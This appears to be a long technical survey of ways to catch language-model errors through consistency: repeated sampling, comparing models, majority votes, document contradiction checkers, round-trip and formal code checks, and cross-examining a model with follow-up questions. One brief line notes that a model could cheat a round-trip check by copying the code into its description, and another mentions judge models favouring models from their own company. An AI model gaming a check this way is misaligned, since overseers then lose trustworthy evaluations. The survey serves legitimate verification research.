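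A small test of newer models gave similar results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. The test used only ten samples per question, and the Claude models made some of the same errors as GPT-4.1.

### What variation and agreement show

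If a question has only one right answer and a model's ten answers to it split seven, two and one, at least three of them are wrong. The most common answer may still be right, but the chance that a single request returns a wrong one is clearly not small.

Agreement among samples shows only that the model gives one answer a high probability. Every sample is drawn from the same probabilities, so taking more of them gives a better estimate of those probabilities but no new information about the world. A few samples are usually enough to reveal that a model is guessing, because its probability is spread over several answers. But if the model has learned a misconception, most of its probability is on one wrong answer, and further samples will probably repeat it.

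This also means that the method can find a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and makes 20 inconsistent errors and five self-consistent ones, while its right answers never vary. Repeated sampling can expose 20 of the 25 errors, or 80%. If a better model makes only five inconsistent errors but still makes five self-consistent ones, repeated sampling can expose only half of its errors. The answers that never vary are about equally reliable for both models, with 75 of 80 right for the first and 90 of 95 for the second. A tester who measured only how often those answers were right would therefore miss the fall from 80% to 50% in the share of errors the method can find.

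## Comparing the answers of different models

Sampling one model repeatedly will not expose a mistake that it makes every time. A second model may not have learned the same mistake, in which case the two answers will differ.

Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 30. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those 30, so the models have at least 30 errors between them, and at least one has 15 or more. The total could be much higher, because both could be wrong on any of the 70 questions where they agree. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the minimum is the same, but both models can also be wrong where they disagree.

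### Alarms without an answer key

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this argument to several graders and to standards a user sets in advance. Its "no-knowledge alarm" goes off when no possible answer key would let every grader meet the standard.

His example comes from MT-Bench, a dataset in which people and models judge which of two chatbot answers is better or call a tie. On 25 pairs, a panel of the dataset's creators chose the first answer 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

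Suppose a user wants both graders to be right on more than 70% of the pairs of each kind. GPT-4 called only three ties, so the answer key can contain at most four. If it had five, GPT-4 would be right on at most 60% of them. GPT-4 chose the first answer only four times, so the key can contain at most five pairs where the first answer is better. The panel chose the second answer ten times, so the key can contain at most 14 pairs where the second is better. These limits add up to 23, but the key has to cover 25 pairs, so at least one grader must fall short on at least one kind of pair, though the totals don't show which.

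Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any standard above 46% would set off the alarm, but his totals do not support a figure that low. If the first answer was really better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both graders could be right on at least two-thirds of each kind of pair, and only standards above two-thirds are impossible to meet.

His paper also lists the individual verdicts, which are more informative than the totals. The list differs from GPT-4's totals by one verdict, but this doesn't change the two-thirds limit. The panel and GPT-4 disagreed on 11 of the 25 pairs, so at least one of them made six or more errors. Measured against a vote of human experts, the panel made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 13. Both were wrong on five of the 14 pairs where they agreed, and comparing their verdicts could not have exposed those errors.

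The experts' vote may be wrong too. Human experts agreed with one another on only about 80% of MT-Bench comparisons, and some pairs may have no right answer. As Corrada-Emmanuel points out, an alarm shows only that no answer key fits the standard, and the mistake may be assuming that a correct key exists. He suggests that researchers who build a key from experts' judgments should report the maximum accuracy those experts could have had, given their disagreements. For example, two experts who disagree on 20% of items can't both be right on more than 90%.

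### What agreement is worth

Disagreement proves that there is an error, while agreement only changes how likely one is. Let B be the share of questions that both models get right, W the share that both get wrong, and s the share of those joint errors in which they give the same wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agreed answer is right is

P(right | agree) = B / (B + W × s)

Each model in the table is right 70% of the time. Only the relationship between their errors changes.

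| Errors | Both right | Same wrong answer | Models agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ten equally likely wrong answers | 49% | 0.9% | 49.9% | 98% |
| Independent, yes-or-no questions | 49% | 9% | 58% | 84% |
| Partly shared | 60% | 12% | 72% | 83% |
| Identical | 70% | 30% | 100% | 70% |

In the first row, both models are wrong on 9% of questions, and in a tenth of those cases they pick the same one of ten wrong answers. An answer they agree on then has a 2% chance of being wrong. In the third row, both are wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, which raises that chance to 17%.

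In the table, models agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative, so a tester can't conclude that a pair that agrees 72% of the time is more reliable than a pair that agrees 50% of the time. Estimating B, W and s requires a sample of questions with known answers.

### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have debated the same problem in terms of witnesses. Erik Olsson reviews the dispute in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (2003, revised in 2025). In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that even rather unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently, because they would be unlikely to choose the same false story from so many. He thought each witness still needed at least a little credibility, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence alone was enough.

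Under the usual definitions, Lewis was right. Let A be the claim and E₁ and E₂ two reports that it is true. The reports are conditionally independent if, once we know whether A is true, learning about one report tells us nothing more about the other. Then Bayes' rule gives

P(A | E₁, E₂) / P(not A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A)] × [P(E₂ | A) / P(E₂ | not A)]

If a report has no credibility, a witness is as likely to make it when claim A is false as when A is true, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 any number of times leaves them unchanged. For example, two models that guess at random among 11 options will sometimes agree, but the agreed answer is right only one time in 11. If both reports have ratios above 1, their agreement makes A more likely than either report would alone.

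The proof depends on these definitions. Michael Huemer, who published an early version of it in 1997, later decided that it did not refute BonJour. He proposed other definitions of independence and lacking credibility, under which agreement between such witnesses can raise the probability of a claim. Olsson replies that the original definitions are far more widely used, and that Huemer showed only that agreement can help under the new ones, not that it must.

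Reports that differ but fit together, such as the statements in a long document, are harder to assess. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, proved that no measure of how well claims fit together can always give the higher score to the set more likely to be true. This holds even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable.

Suppose we compare two sets of three claims, with each claim in a set reported by a different witness. Before the reports, each set has a 10% chance of being entirely true. The first set has a 10% chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80% chance of being entirely false. The second has a 60% chance of containing exactly two false claims and a 30% chance of being entirely false. If witnesses are ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, the reports raise the first set's chance of being entirely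 true to 90% and the second's to 94%. If they are only twice as likely, the chances are 40% and 35%. A measure based only on the claims, and not on the witnesses' reliability, ranks the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

Coherence can still correlate with accuracy, as it did in the forecasting tests. But a tester can't rank any two sets of claims by coherence without considering how reliable their sources are.

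### Programs that fail together

Engineers relied on agreement between separate programs well before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system compares the outputs and uses the majority result. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson describe systems that used two programs and treated a disagreement as a warning. On the Airbus A310, the slat and flap controls disconnected if the two outputs stayed too far apart, and Swedish State Railways switched its signals to red if its two programs disagreed.

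Some engineers also proposed making testing cheaper by running two programs on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the programs agreed. This works only if the programs rarely make the same mistake.

To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. They told the students not to discuss the project and required every version to pass 200 random tests. They then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

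Every version passed more than 99% of the tests, and six never failed. But as many as eight versions failed the same test. Even if all 27 had failed independently on 1% of inputs, the chance of eight or more failing the same test at least once in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000. Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", as quoted by Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software.

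The shared failures show that separate authors tend to have trouble with the same inputs. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest. But the experiment does not show that the failing programs always gave the same wrong output. Each test produced 241 results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure, so two programs could fail the same test in different ways. In that case, comparing their outputs would have exposed the problem.

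Independence is even harder to establish for programs that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify assuming it at such high levels of reliability. The question has become more practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

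### Different models, same wrong answers

The largest study of shared errors in language models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They used existing multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, covering 71 models on Stanford's Helm and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong.

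On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

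Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, but accuracy mattered more on Helm. Coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the rate at which two models' wrong answers matched, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. The rate was higher still when both models were accurate. More accurate models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to catch by comparing answers.

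The questions may explain part of this pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and more accurate models may choose those more often. Two models could then give the same wrong answer because each handled most of the question correctly, not because they learned the same misconception.

Shared errors also distort scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another, because any mistake the two models share counts as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges in this way overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a right answer counted as wrong wherever the judge was mistaken.

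In a small comparison, Ding found shared errors between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them. Their general preferences for certain options would have led to about five matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on six of 12 questions, too few to rule out chance.

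### When the majority is wrong

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested whether a vote among 15 models would improve on individual answers. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

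Manrique and colleagues' vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten points more accurate than the average model, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. Their conclusion that voting does not help because models fail together is therefore too strong. Correlated errors contributed to the vote's loss to Gemini, but so did giving equal weight to models that were right less than 60% of the time. *Diversity Matters* (2026) notes that weaker models can outvote stronger ones, especially when their errors are correlated.

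Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. Several of the hardest questions were about a document that the models had not received, and one option read "thirty percent (10%)". The models also tended to avoid answers such as "both" and "none of the above". If 15 models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is worth checking as well as the models.

Adding more models to a vote can't remove errors that they share. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if some questions mislead every voter, so that each is less than 50% likely to be right, a large enough vote will almost certainly get those questions wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest error rate a vote can reach, assuming that the models are equally accurate and their errors are all correlated to the same degree:

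lowest error rate = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here α is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how much the models' success depends on something they share, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (entirely). If each model is wrong 30% of the time, a vote with an unlimited number of models is still wrong about 5% of the time when ρ is 0.1, and about 23% of the time when ρ is 0.5.

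### Choosing dissimilar models

It makes sense to compare models that are unlikely to share errors, but whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to this. In the Colombian test, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were more like Gemini 3.1 Pro's than like Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, that comparison counted right answers as well as wrong ones, so two accurate models would look alike even if their errors differed.

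Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared errors without first collecting any. They did not use records of how the models were built. Instead, they asked 38 models to answer 100 open-ended prompts up to 50 times each, and measured how well the answers compressed together. A compression program saves space by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space together. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

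distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. The researchers then adjusted for how often each character appeared, so that the measure depended mainly on the order of the text.

Pairs of models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 after allowing for the models' ability and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The correlation was negative on every benchmark, but clear on only four when each was considered alone. The most distant pairs had about half as many shared errors beyond the level expected by chance as the closest pairs. Distance is therefore a useful but weak clue for choosing models, and Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing distant models improves a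 vote.

Other evidence on the value of dissimilar models is mixed. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine forecasts from 15 models. The program gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), while a model's accuracy rank had almost no effect on its weight. But *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites research on systems that predate language models, in which measures of diversity were only weakly and inconsistently related to the accuracy of a combined system. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. Firms hired better applicants when they used the newest models than when they chose models at random, even though the newest models' errors were more correlated.

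The checker's accuracy matters when looking for errors too, because a weak checker causes many disagreements through its own mistakes. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and the checker gets only 60% right but never repeats the model's wrong answers. The checker will expose all five errors, but it will also disagree with about 38 right answers, so a person has to review 43 questions. Now suppose the checker gets 95 right too, and both models are wrong on three questions and give the same wrong answer on two of them. They disagree on only five questions, three of which are errors by the first model, but its other two errors go unnoticed. The weaker checker is the better choice if a missed error would be very harmful and people have time to review 43 answers.

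## Cross-checking reports, code and other work products

In the checks so far, the tester chose the questions and so knew which answers had to agree. A finished report doesn't come with a list of statements that must agree. It may give a company's revenue on page 3 and again on page 40, with nothing to connect the two sentences. The checker has to find the passages about the same thing before it can test whether they are consistent.

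Cross-checking documents usually takes four steps. A language model splits the text into short claims that make sense on their own, so that "It opened a year later" becomes "The Leeds factory opened in 2019". A search finds other claims about the same thing. A model judges whether the claims conflict, and a person reviews the conflicts it reports.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes a contradiction about when François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Duke of Châtellerault. One Wikipedia passage gives the year as 1515, while a table elsewhere in Wikipedia gives 1492, the year he was born. An ordinary fact-checker verifying the 1515 date could stop at the passage that supports it, but a consistency checker has to keep looking for anything that contradicts it.

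### Too many pairs

Comparing claims in pairs can raise many false alarms. A report with 300 claims has 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flags even 0.5% of them produces about 224 false conflicts. If the report also contains five real conflicts and the checker finds them all, only about one alarm in 46 is real. Longer reports produce more false alarms because doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

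Searching for related claims first makes the task manageable. If the checker compares each claim with only the ten most closely related ones, it has at most 3,000 pairs to judge and would report about 15 false conflicts at the same error rate. The error rate would probably rise, though, because closely related claims are the easiest to confuse.

The search can also miss real conflicts. "The trial enrolled only women" contradicts "Two participants developed prostate cancer", but a search for claims about enrolment may not find a sentence about cancer. Semnani and colleagues designed their system, CLAIRE, to reduce this problem. It alternates between searching and judging for up to ten steps, so that findings from one step can guide the next search.

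Another option is to give the whole report to one model. *TVIR* (2026), which evaluates AI-written reports that combine text and images, prompts a model to count the contradictions in a report and ignore whether its statements are true. This avoids listing pairs, but the model has to notice contradictions between sentences that may be many pages apart. People find this hard too, especially in unfamiliar texts, according to psychological research cited in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026).

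### Contradictions in Wikipedia

To estimate how often Wikipedia contradicts itself, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23 of those (52%) were real conflicts. At least 3.3% of the sampled facts therefore conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. Allowing for sampling error, the researchers estimated the rate for all of Wikipedia at between 1.6% and 5.0%, which would be tens of millions of facts. The true rate could be higher, because nobody knows how many conflicts CLAIRE missed.

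They also built a test set of 955 facts, 331 of which people had confirmed as inconsistent. More than half of those conflicts were about numbers, and many of the numbers differed by only one, such as a date that was off by a year. On the half of the set reserved for testing, CLAIRE was right about 69.3% of the facts. Labelling every fact consistent would have been right for 59%, so the system was useful but far from reliable on its own. The "consistent" labels are less certain than the others because annotators, who read an average of 21 passages before giving one, could not search all of Wikipedia.

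CLAIRE did better as an assistant. In a study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE than with other tools in the same amount of time.

### How many alarms are real

Results for other kinds of document vary widely. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested a checker on published AI research papers. Human researchers reviewed everything it flagged in 60 papers, and a separate test measured how many of 90 deliberately inserted mistakes it found. Not all of these mistakes were contradictions, since a formula can be wrong without conflicting with anything else. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) looked for contradictions in ten privacy policies. *LegalWiz* (2025) used legal documents to compare a language model with a faster filter that classifies whether one text contradicts another.

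| Study | Checker | Alarms that were real | Known errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semnani and colleagues | CLAIRE | 52% | n/a |
| *To Err Is Human* | AI checker | 83% | 60% |
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* | Worst prompt | 9% | n/a |
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* | Best prompt | 26% | n/a |
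| *LegalWiz* | Fast filter | 37% | 82% |
| *LegalWiz* | Language model | 74% | 76% |

These figures can't be used to rank the checkers, because the share of alarms that are real depends on how many errors the documents contain. A checker that looks precise on error-filled papers could produce mostly false alarms on clean ones. Older, specialised tools did even worse on the privacy policies, where all five contradictions they reported were false alarms.

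In *LegalWiz*, combining the filter with the language model raised the F1 score, which balances the two percentages in the table, to 89.5%. That is surprisingly high, because if the language model received only what the filter had flagged, the combination could find at most 81.6% of the contradictions. About 99% of its alarms would then have to be real to reach that score. Perhaps the combined system kept some of what the filter had not flagged.

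Reviewing alarms takes time, but people seem to be better at it than at checking claims from scratch. In Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Working alone, they were right about only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew. An AI checker then challenged their verdicts with evidence and written reasons, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, accuracy reached 90.9%. This suggests that a checker that flags a contradiction should give the reviewer both claims and the evidence for each, though the experiment didn't test contradictions specifically.

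### Sound parts that do not fit together

Suppose an AI system writes two modules for a hospital. The first reads a patient's weight and passes it on in pounds. The second calculates a dose of 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. A reviewer tests them separately, and the first correctly returns 154 for a 154-pound patient, while the second correctly returns 350 mg for an input of 70. But when the modules run together, the second treats 154 as kilograms, so the same patient, who weighs 70 kg, gets 770 mg instead of 350 mg.

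Comparing each module with its own description may not reveal the problem, because both descriptions could call the number "weight". The checker has to compare what the first module sends with what the second expects, including the unit. If neither description gives a unit, the checker can read the code or run the two modules together on data for a patient whose dose is easy to work out.

Research papers have similar faults. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) collected 384 inconsistencies from 353 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Mismatches between a figure and the text were among the most common, and a reader who checked the figure and the text separately might have accepted both.

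Dividing work among AI agents makes this kind of error harder to catch. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks, which involve looking for problems before a business deal. For example, they changed a figure in some documents but not in others. They had three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, read the documents and write a report on possible problems. The researchers did not mention the conflicts, so the test measured whether the models would notice them during ordinary work.

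A single agent read both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 16.2%. In another version of the test, workers did all the reading for a lead agent, each with its own share of the documents. Together the workers read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but the final report flagged the conflict in only 13.2%. The difference between 16.2% and 13.2% could be due to chance. The workers reported both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had read, so the lead agent often had nothing to compare.

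Detection also depended on how the reading was divided among workers. When one worker had read both figures, the system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, it flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent. Letting the lead agent choose whether to delegate gave the best overall result, 24.2%.

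### Three versions of one program

A checker can test code more strictly than prose because it can run the code and sometimes prove things about it. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares three versions of the same intention: the code, a plain-English description, and formal annotations that state in logic what the code must do.

For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations require the list to have at least one number, and the result to be in the list and no smaller than any number in it. The researchers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that can prove that code meets its annotations for every possible input. But the proof covers only what the annotations specify. If they didn't require the result to be in the list, a function that returned the largest number plus 100 would pass.

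Clover therefore also tests whether each version contains enough information to rebuild the others. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4 one version, has it write another from that, and compares the result with the original.

| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
| Description | Code | Runs both on five inputs |
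| Description | Annotations | Dafny tries to prove them equivalent |
| Annotations | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 judges whether they mean the same |

The proof that the code meets its annotations is the sixth check, and a program has to pass all six. Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook-style programs and four faulty variants of each. All 240 faulty variants passed Dafny's verifier because their code still met their annotations, but Clover rejected every one. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs, or 52 when it could try each check up to ten times. Most of the false alarms came from GPT-4's mistakes in rebuilding, often in Dafny's syntax.

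Each check was much weaker alone than the full set. In one group of 60 faulty variants, the researchers had weakened both the annotations and the description. With ten tries allowed, no single check rejected more than 43 of these variants, but every variant failed at least one check.

Clover also found errors that people had made. The researchers ran it on 33 programs from an existing dataset that people had translated into Dafny by hand. Clover rejected nine, and six of those were faulty. In five, the description contradicted the conditions on the input, and in the sixth the annotations were too weak. The other three rejections were false alarms, and all 24 programs it accepted were correct.

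*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) replaced one of the rebuilding steps with a proof. Dafny first checks that the code meets its annotations, as before. It then tries to prove that the annotations allow no result except the one the code gives. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the annotations require only that the result be at least a. The second proof fails because the annotations also allow a + 100. Once both proofs succeed, a model translates the annotations back into ordinary language so that users can confirm that this is what they wanted.

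This standard is hard to meet. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model tested, solved 75.81% of Clover's problems but none of the 2,389 harder ones in the new benchmark, even with four attempts at each. Newer models have since replaced it and may solve some of them.

### Round trips

Formal annotations are rare in ordinary software. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) describes a check that needs only the code and a way to test it. A model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers then delete the code, and the model rewrites it from the description. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes the same tests as the old.

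The model can sometimes guess the missing code from the rest of the file, so the score subtracts how often it succeeds when an uninformative note replaces the description. On one set of functions, DeepSeekCoder 33B rebuilt 40.2% with a description and about 10% without one. PaLM 2-S rebuilt about 8% either way, so its descriptions didn't help.

Across seven models, round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.96 with scores on the usual version of the same test, which uses human-written descriptions. That makes the method useful for comparing models, but a failed round trip doesn't necessarily mean the code is faulty, because the description may have left something out. A model could also cheat by copying the code into its description, though the length limit makes this harder.

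A successful round trip also doesn't show that the original code was right. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders of $100 or more, but the code gives it only above $100. An accurate description will include the mistake, and so will the new code written from it. The check is more likely to reveal the error if the model describes what the programmer seems to have intended, because the new code may behave differently at exactly $100.

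Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, extended the round trip to whole projects. Their system, PROOF, writes a structured description of every function and how it connects to the others, then rebuilds the project from the descriptions alone. Its score is

fidelity = tests that both versions pass / tests that the original passes

If the original passes 90 of 100 tests and the new version passes 81 of those 90, fidelity is 90%. The ten tests that the original failed don't count, because the researchers wanted to know whether the descriptions preserved what already worked, not whether the project had bugs.

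PROOF was tried on three widely used Python projects. On the first attempt, the new versions passed 84.9% of the tests for Flask, 83.5% for Seaborn and none for Pytest, the largest. A few mistakes in how the parts of a project connect can make all of its tests fail, so the zero doesn't mean that every function was wrong. After two rounds of repairs, the figures were 100%, 100% and 96.8%. But the repairs were based on the tests that had failed, so the later scores are weak evidence about behaviour that the tests don't cover.

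Researchers have also tried other kinds of round trip. *ConsistencyChecker* (2025) puts code through a chain of changes and compares the outputs of the versions, so it doesn't need to be given the correct outputs. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) asked models to predict a piece of code's output and then recover the original input from the result. The models often lost information or invented details.

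### When every version is wrong

Suppose the model that writes the shop's software misreads "$100 or more" as "more than $100". It may repeat this misreading in the code, the description and the annotations, and all six of Clover's checks will then pass. Sun and colleagues did not test programs whose three versions were wrong in the same way. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) notes that round trips carry the same risk, because a false claim goes undetected if both directions share an error. A second model may not solve this problem of correlated errors if it works from the first model's description. The checker needs something the first model did not write, such as the customer's original request.

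### Differences that are not errors

Many apparent conflicts disappear once a person looks at the context. If a table lists 200 patients and the summary gives results for 180, one of the numbers could be wrong, or 20 patients could have left the study before it ended. CLAIRE raised false alarms over rounded numbers, translated titles, facts from different dates and different people with the same name. It could also treat two people's opposing beliefs as a contradiction, even though people can disagree.

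Some of these mistakes start when the checker extracts the claims. "The company has 400 employees" and "The company has 650 employees" can both be true on different dates, but they look incompatible if the dates are left out. Keeping the date, unit, definition and group of people with each claim prevents some false conflicts and helps expose real ones, such as the one between pounds and kilograms in the hospital example.

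Comparing pairs also misses contradictions that involve three or more claims, such as a budget whose lines don't add up to its total. A program can add up the budget, but most prose can't be checked this way. *MAGIC* (2025), a benchmark that includes conflicts requiring several steps of reasoning, concluded that the models of the time could not reliably detect or locate conflicts.

### Mistakes by the checker

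Two checkers can have the same overall accuracy and make very different mistakes. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether AI-written answers contradicted their source material or went beyond it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers a model flags and the share of good answers it passes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and a much cheaper model from Perplexity both scored about 82.7%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones, while Perplexity's model missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

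At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 answers were bad, GPT-6 Sol would catch about 19 of them and raise 282 false alarms, while Perplexity's model would catch about 14 and raise 31. Contradictions within a single text were harder to detect. GPT-6 Sol had the best balanced accuracy, 77.1%. Another of the cheaper models missed 49% of the contradictions that earlier researchers had inserted into documents.

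An average can also hide a complete failure on one type of error. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check whether models' written reasoning matched their answers. On 60 transcripts with known labels, 96% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 71% of the transcripts it should have. But it correctly identified none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. That sample is small, and Santano suggests the examples may have been too subtle.

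Several checkers can find more errors together than any one of them alone, but they can also all miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, while all the systems together found 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also have accumulated with more systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. A deleted sentence cannot contradict anything, so a consistency check can reveal the gap only if another part of the paper depends on what is missing.

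## Questioning a model to draw out contradictions

A checker can compare only the claims that a finished report contains, and these may all be consistent. The checker can then ask the model for more details, and each new answer has to be consistent with the report and the earlier answers.

Cross-examination is an interactive check that uses follow-up questions meant to draw out a contradiction with an earlier answer. Each follow-up depends on the model's last answer, whereas the questions in the forecasting tests were all fixed in advance. If the model cites a paper, for example, the checker can ask who wrote it.

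### Who wrote the paper?

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tried to detect these citations without looking them up. They asked six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics. A web search for the exact titles found nothing for 47% of GPT-4's references, and the other models did worse.

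For each title, the researchers asked the same model in three separate sessions who the authors were. The model then estimated how much each pair of answers overlapped, and the score was the average of the three estimates. If two sessions gave the same names and the third gave entirely different ones, the overlaps would be 100%, 0% and 0%, for a score of 33%.

A paper has only one list of authors, so if a model gives two different lists, at least one is wrong. But differing lists don't prove that the paper is invented, because the model may have learned a real paper's title without learning who wrote it.

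Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who are making up a story can easily both say "yes" when asked if the suspect had a gun, but they are less likely to agree when asked what the suspect was holding. Repeated sampling also compares separate answers, but asking about authors draws out a detail that the original answer left out.

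For GPT-4, the author question had an AUROC of 0.88, about the same as asking ten times whether the paper existed (0.89). The author question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models. Neither method worked well on the three weakest models. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a publication index would be more accurate than either method, but no such index exists for most invented facts.

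Some invented references passed the test because their titles suggested an author. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

### An examiner and a witness

In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), a second model chooses the questions. One model, the examinee, makes a claim, and the other, the examiner, asks questions about it. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask more questions, for up to five rounds, and then judges whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles with different instructions.

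In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim. But the examinee also calls Hera the goddess of marriage, so whether it contradicted itself is debatable. An examiner's verdict is a judgment and doesn't prove an error the way a violation of a hard rule does.

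The table shows the results when OpenAI's GPT-3 played both roles, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Method | False claims found | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | 20% | 76% |
| Examination without follow-up questions | 68% | 73% |
| One examination with follow-up questions | 68% | 77% |
| Majority verdict of three examinations | 75% | 81% |

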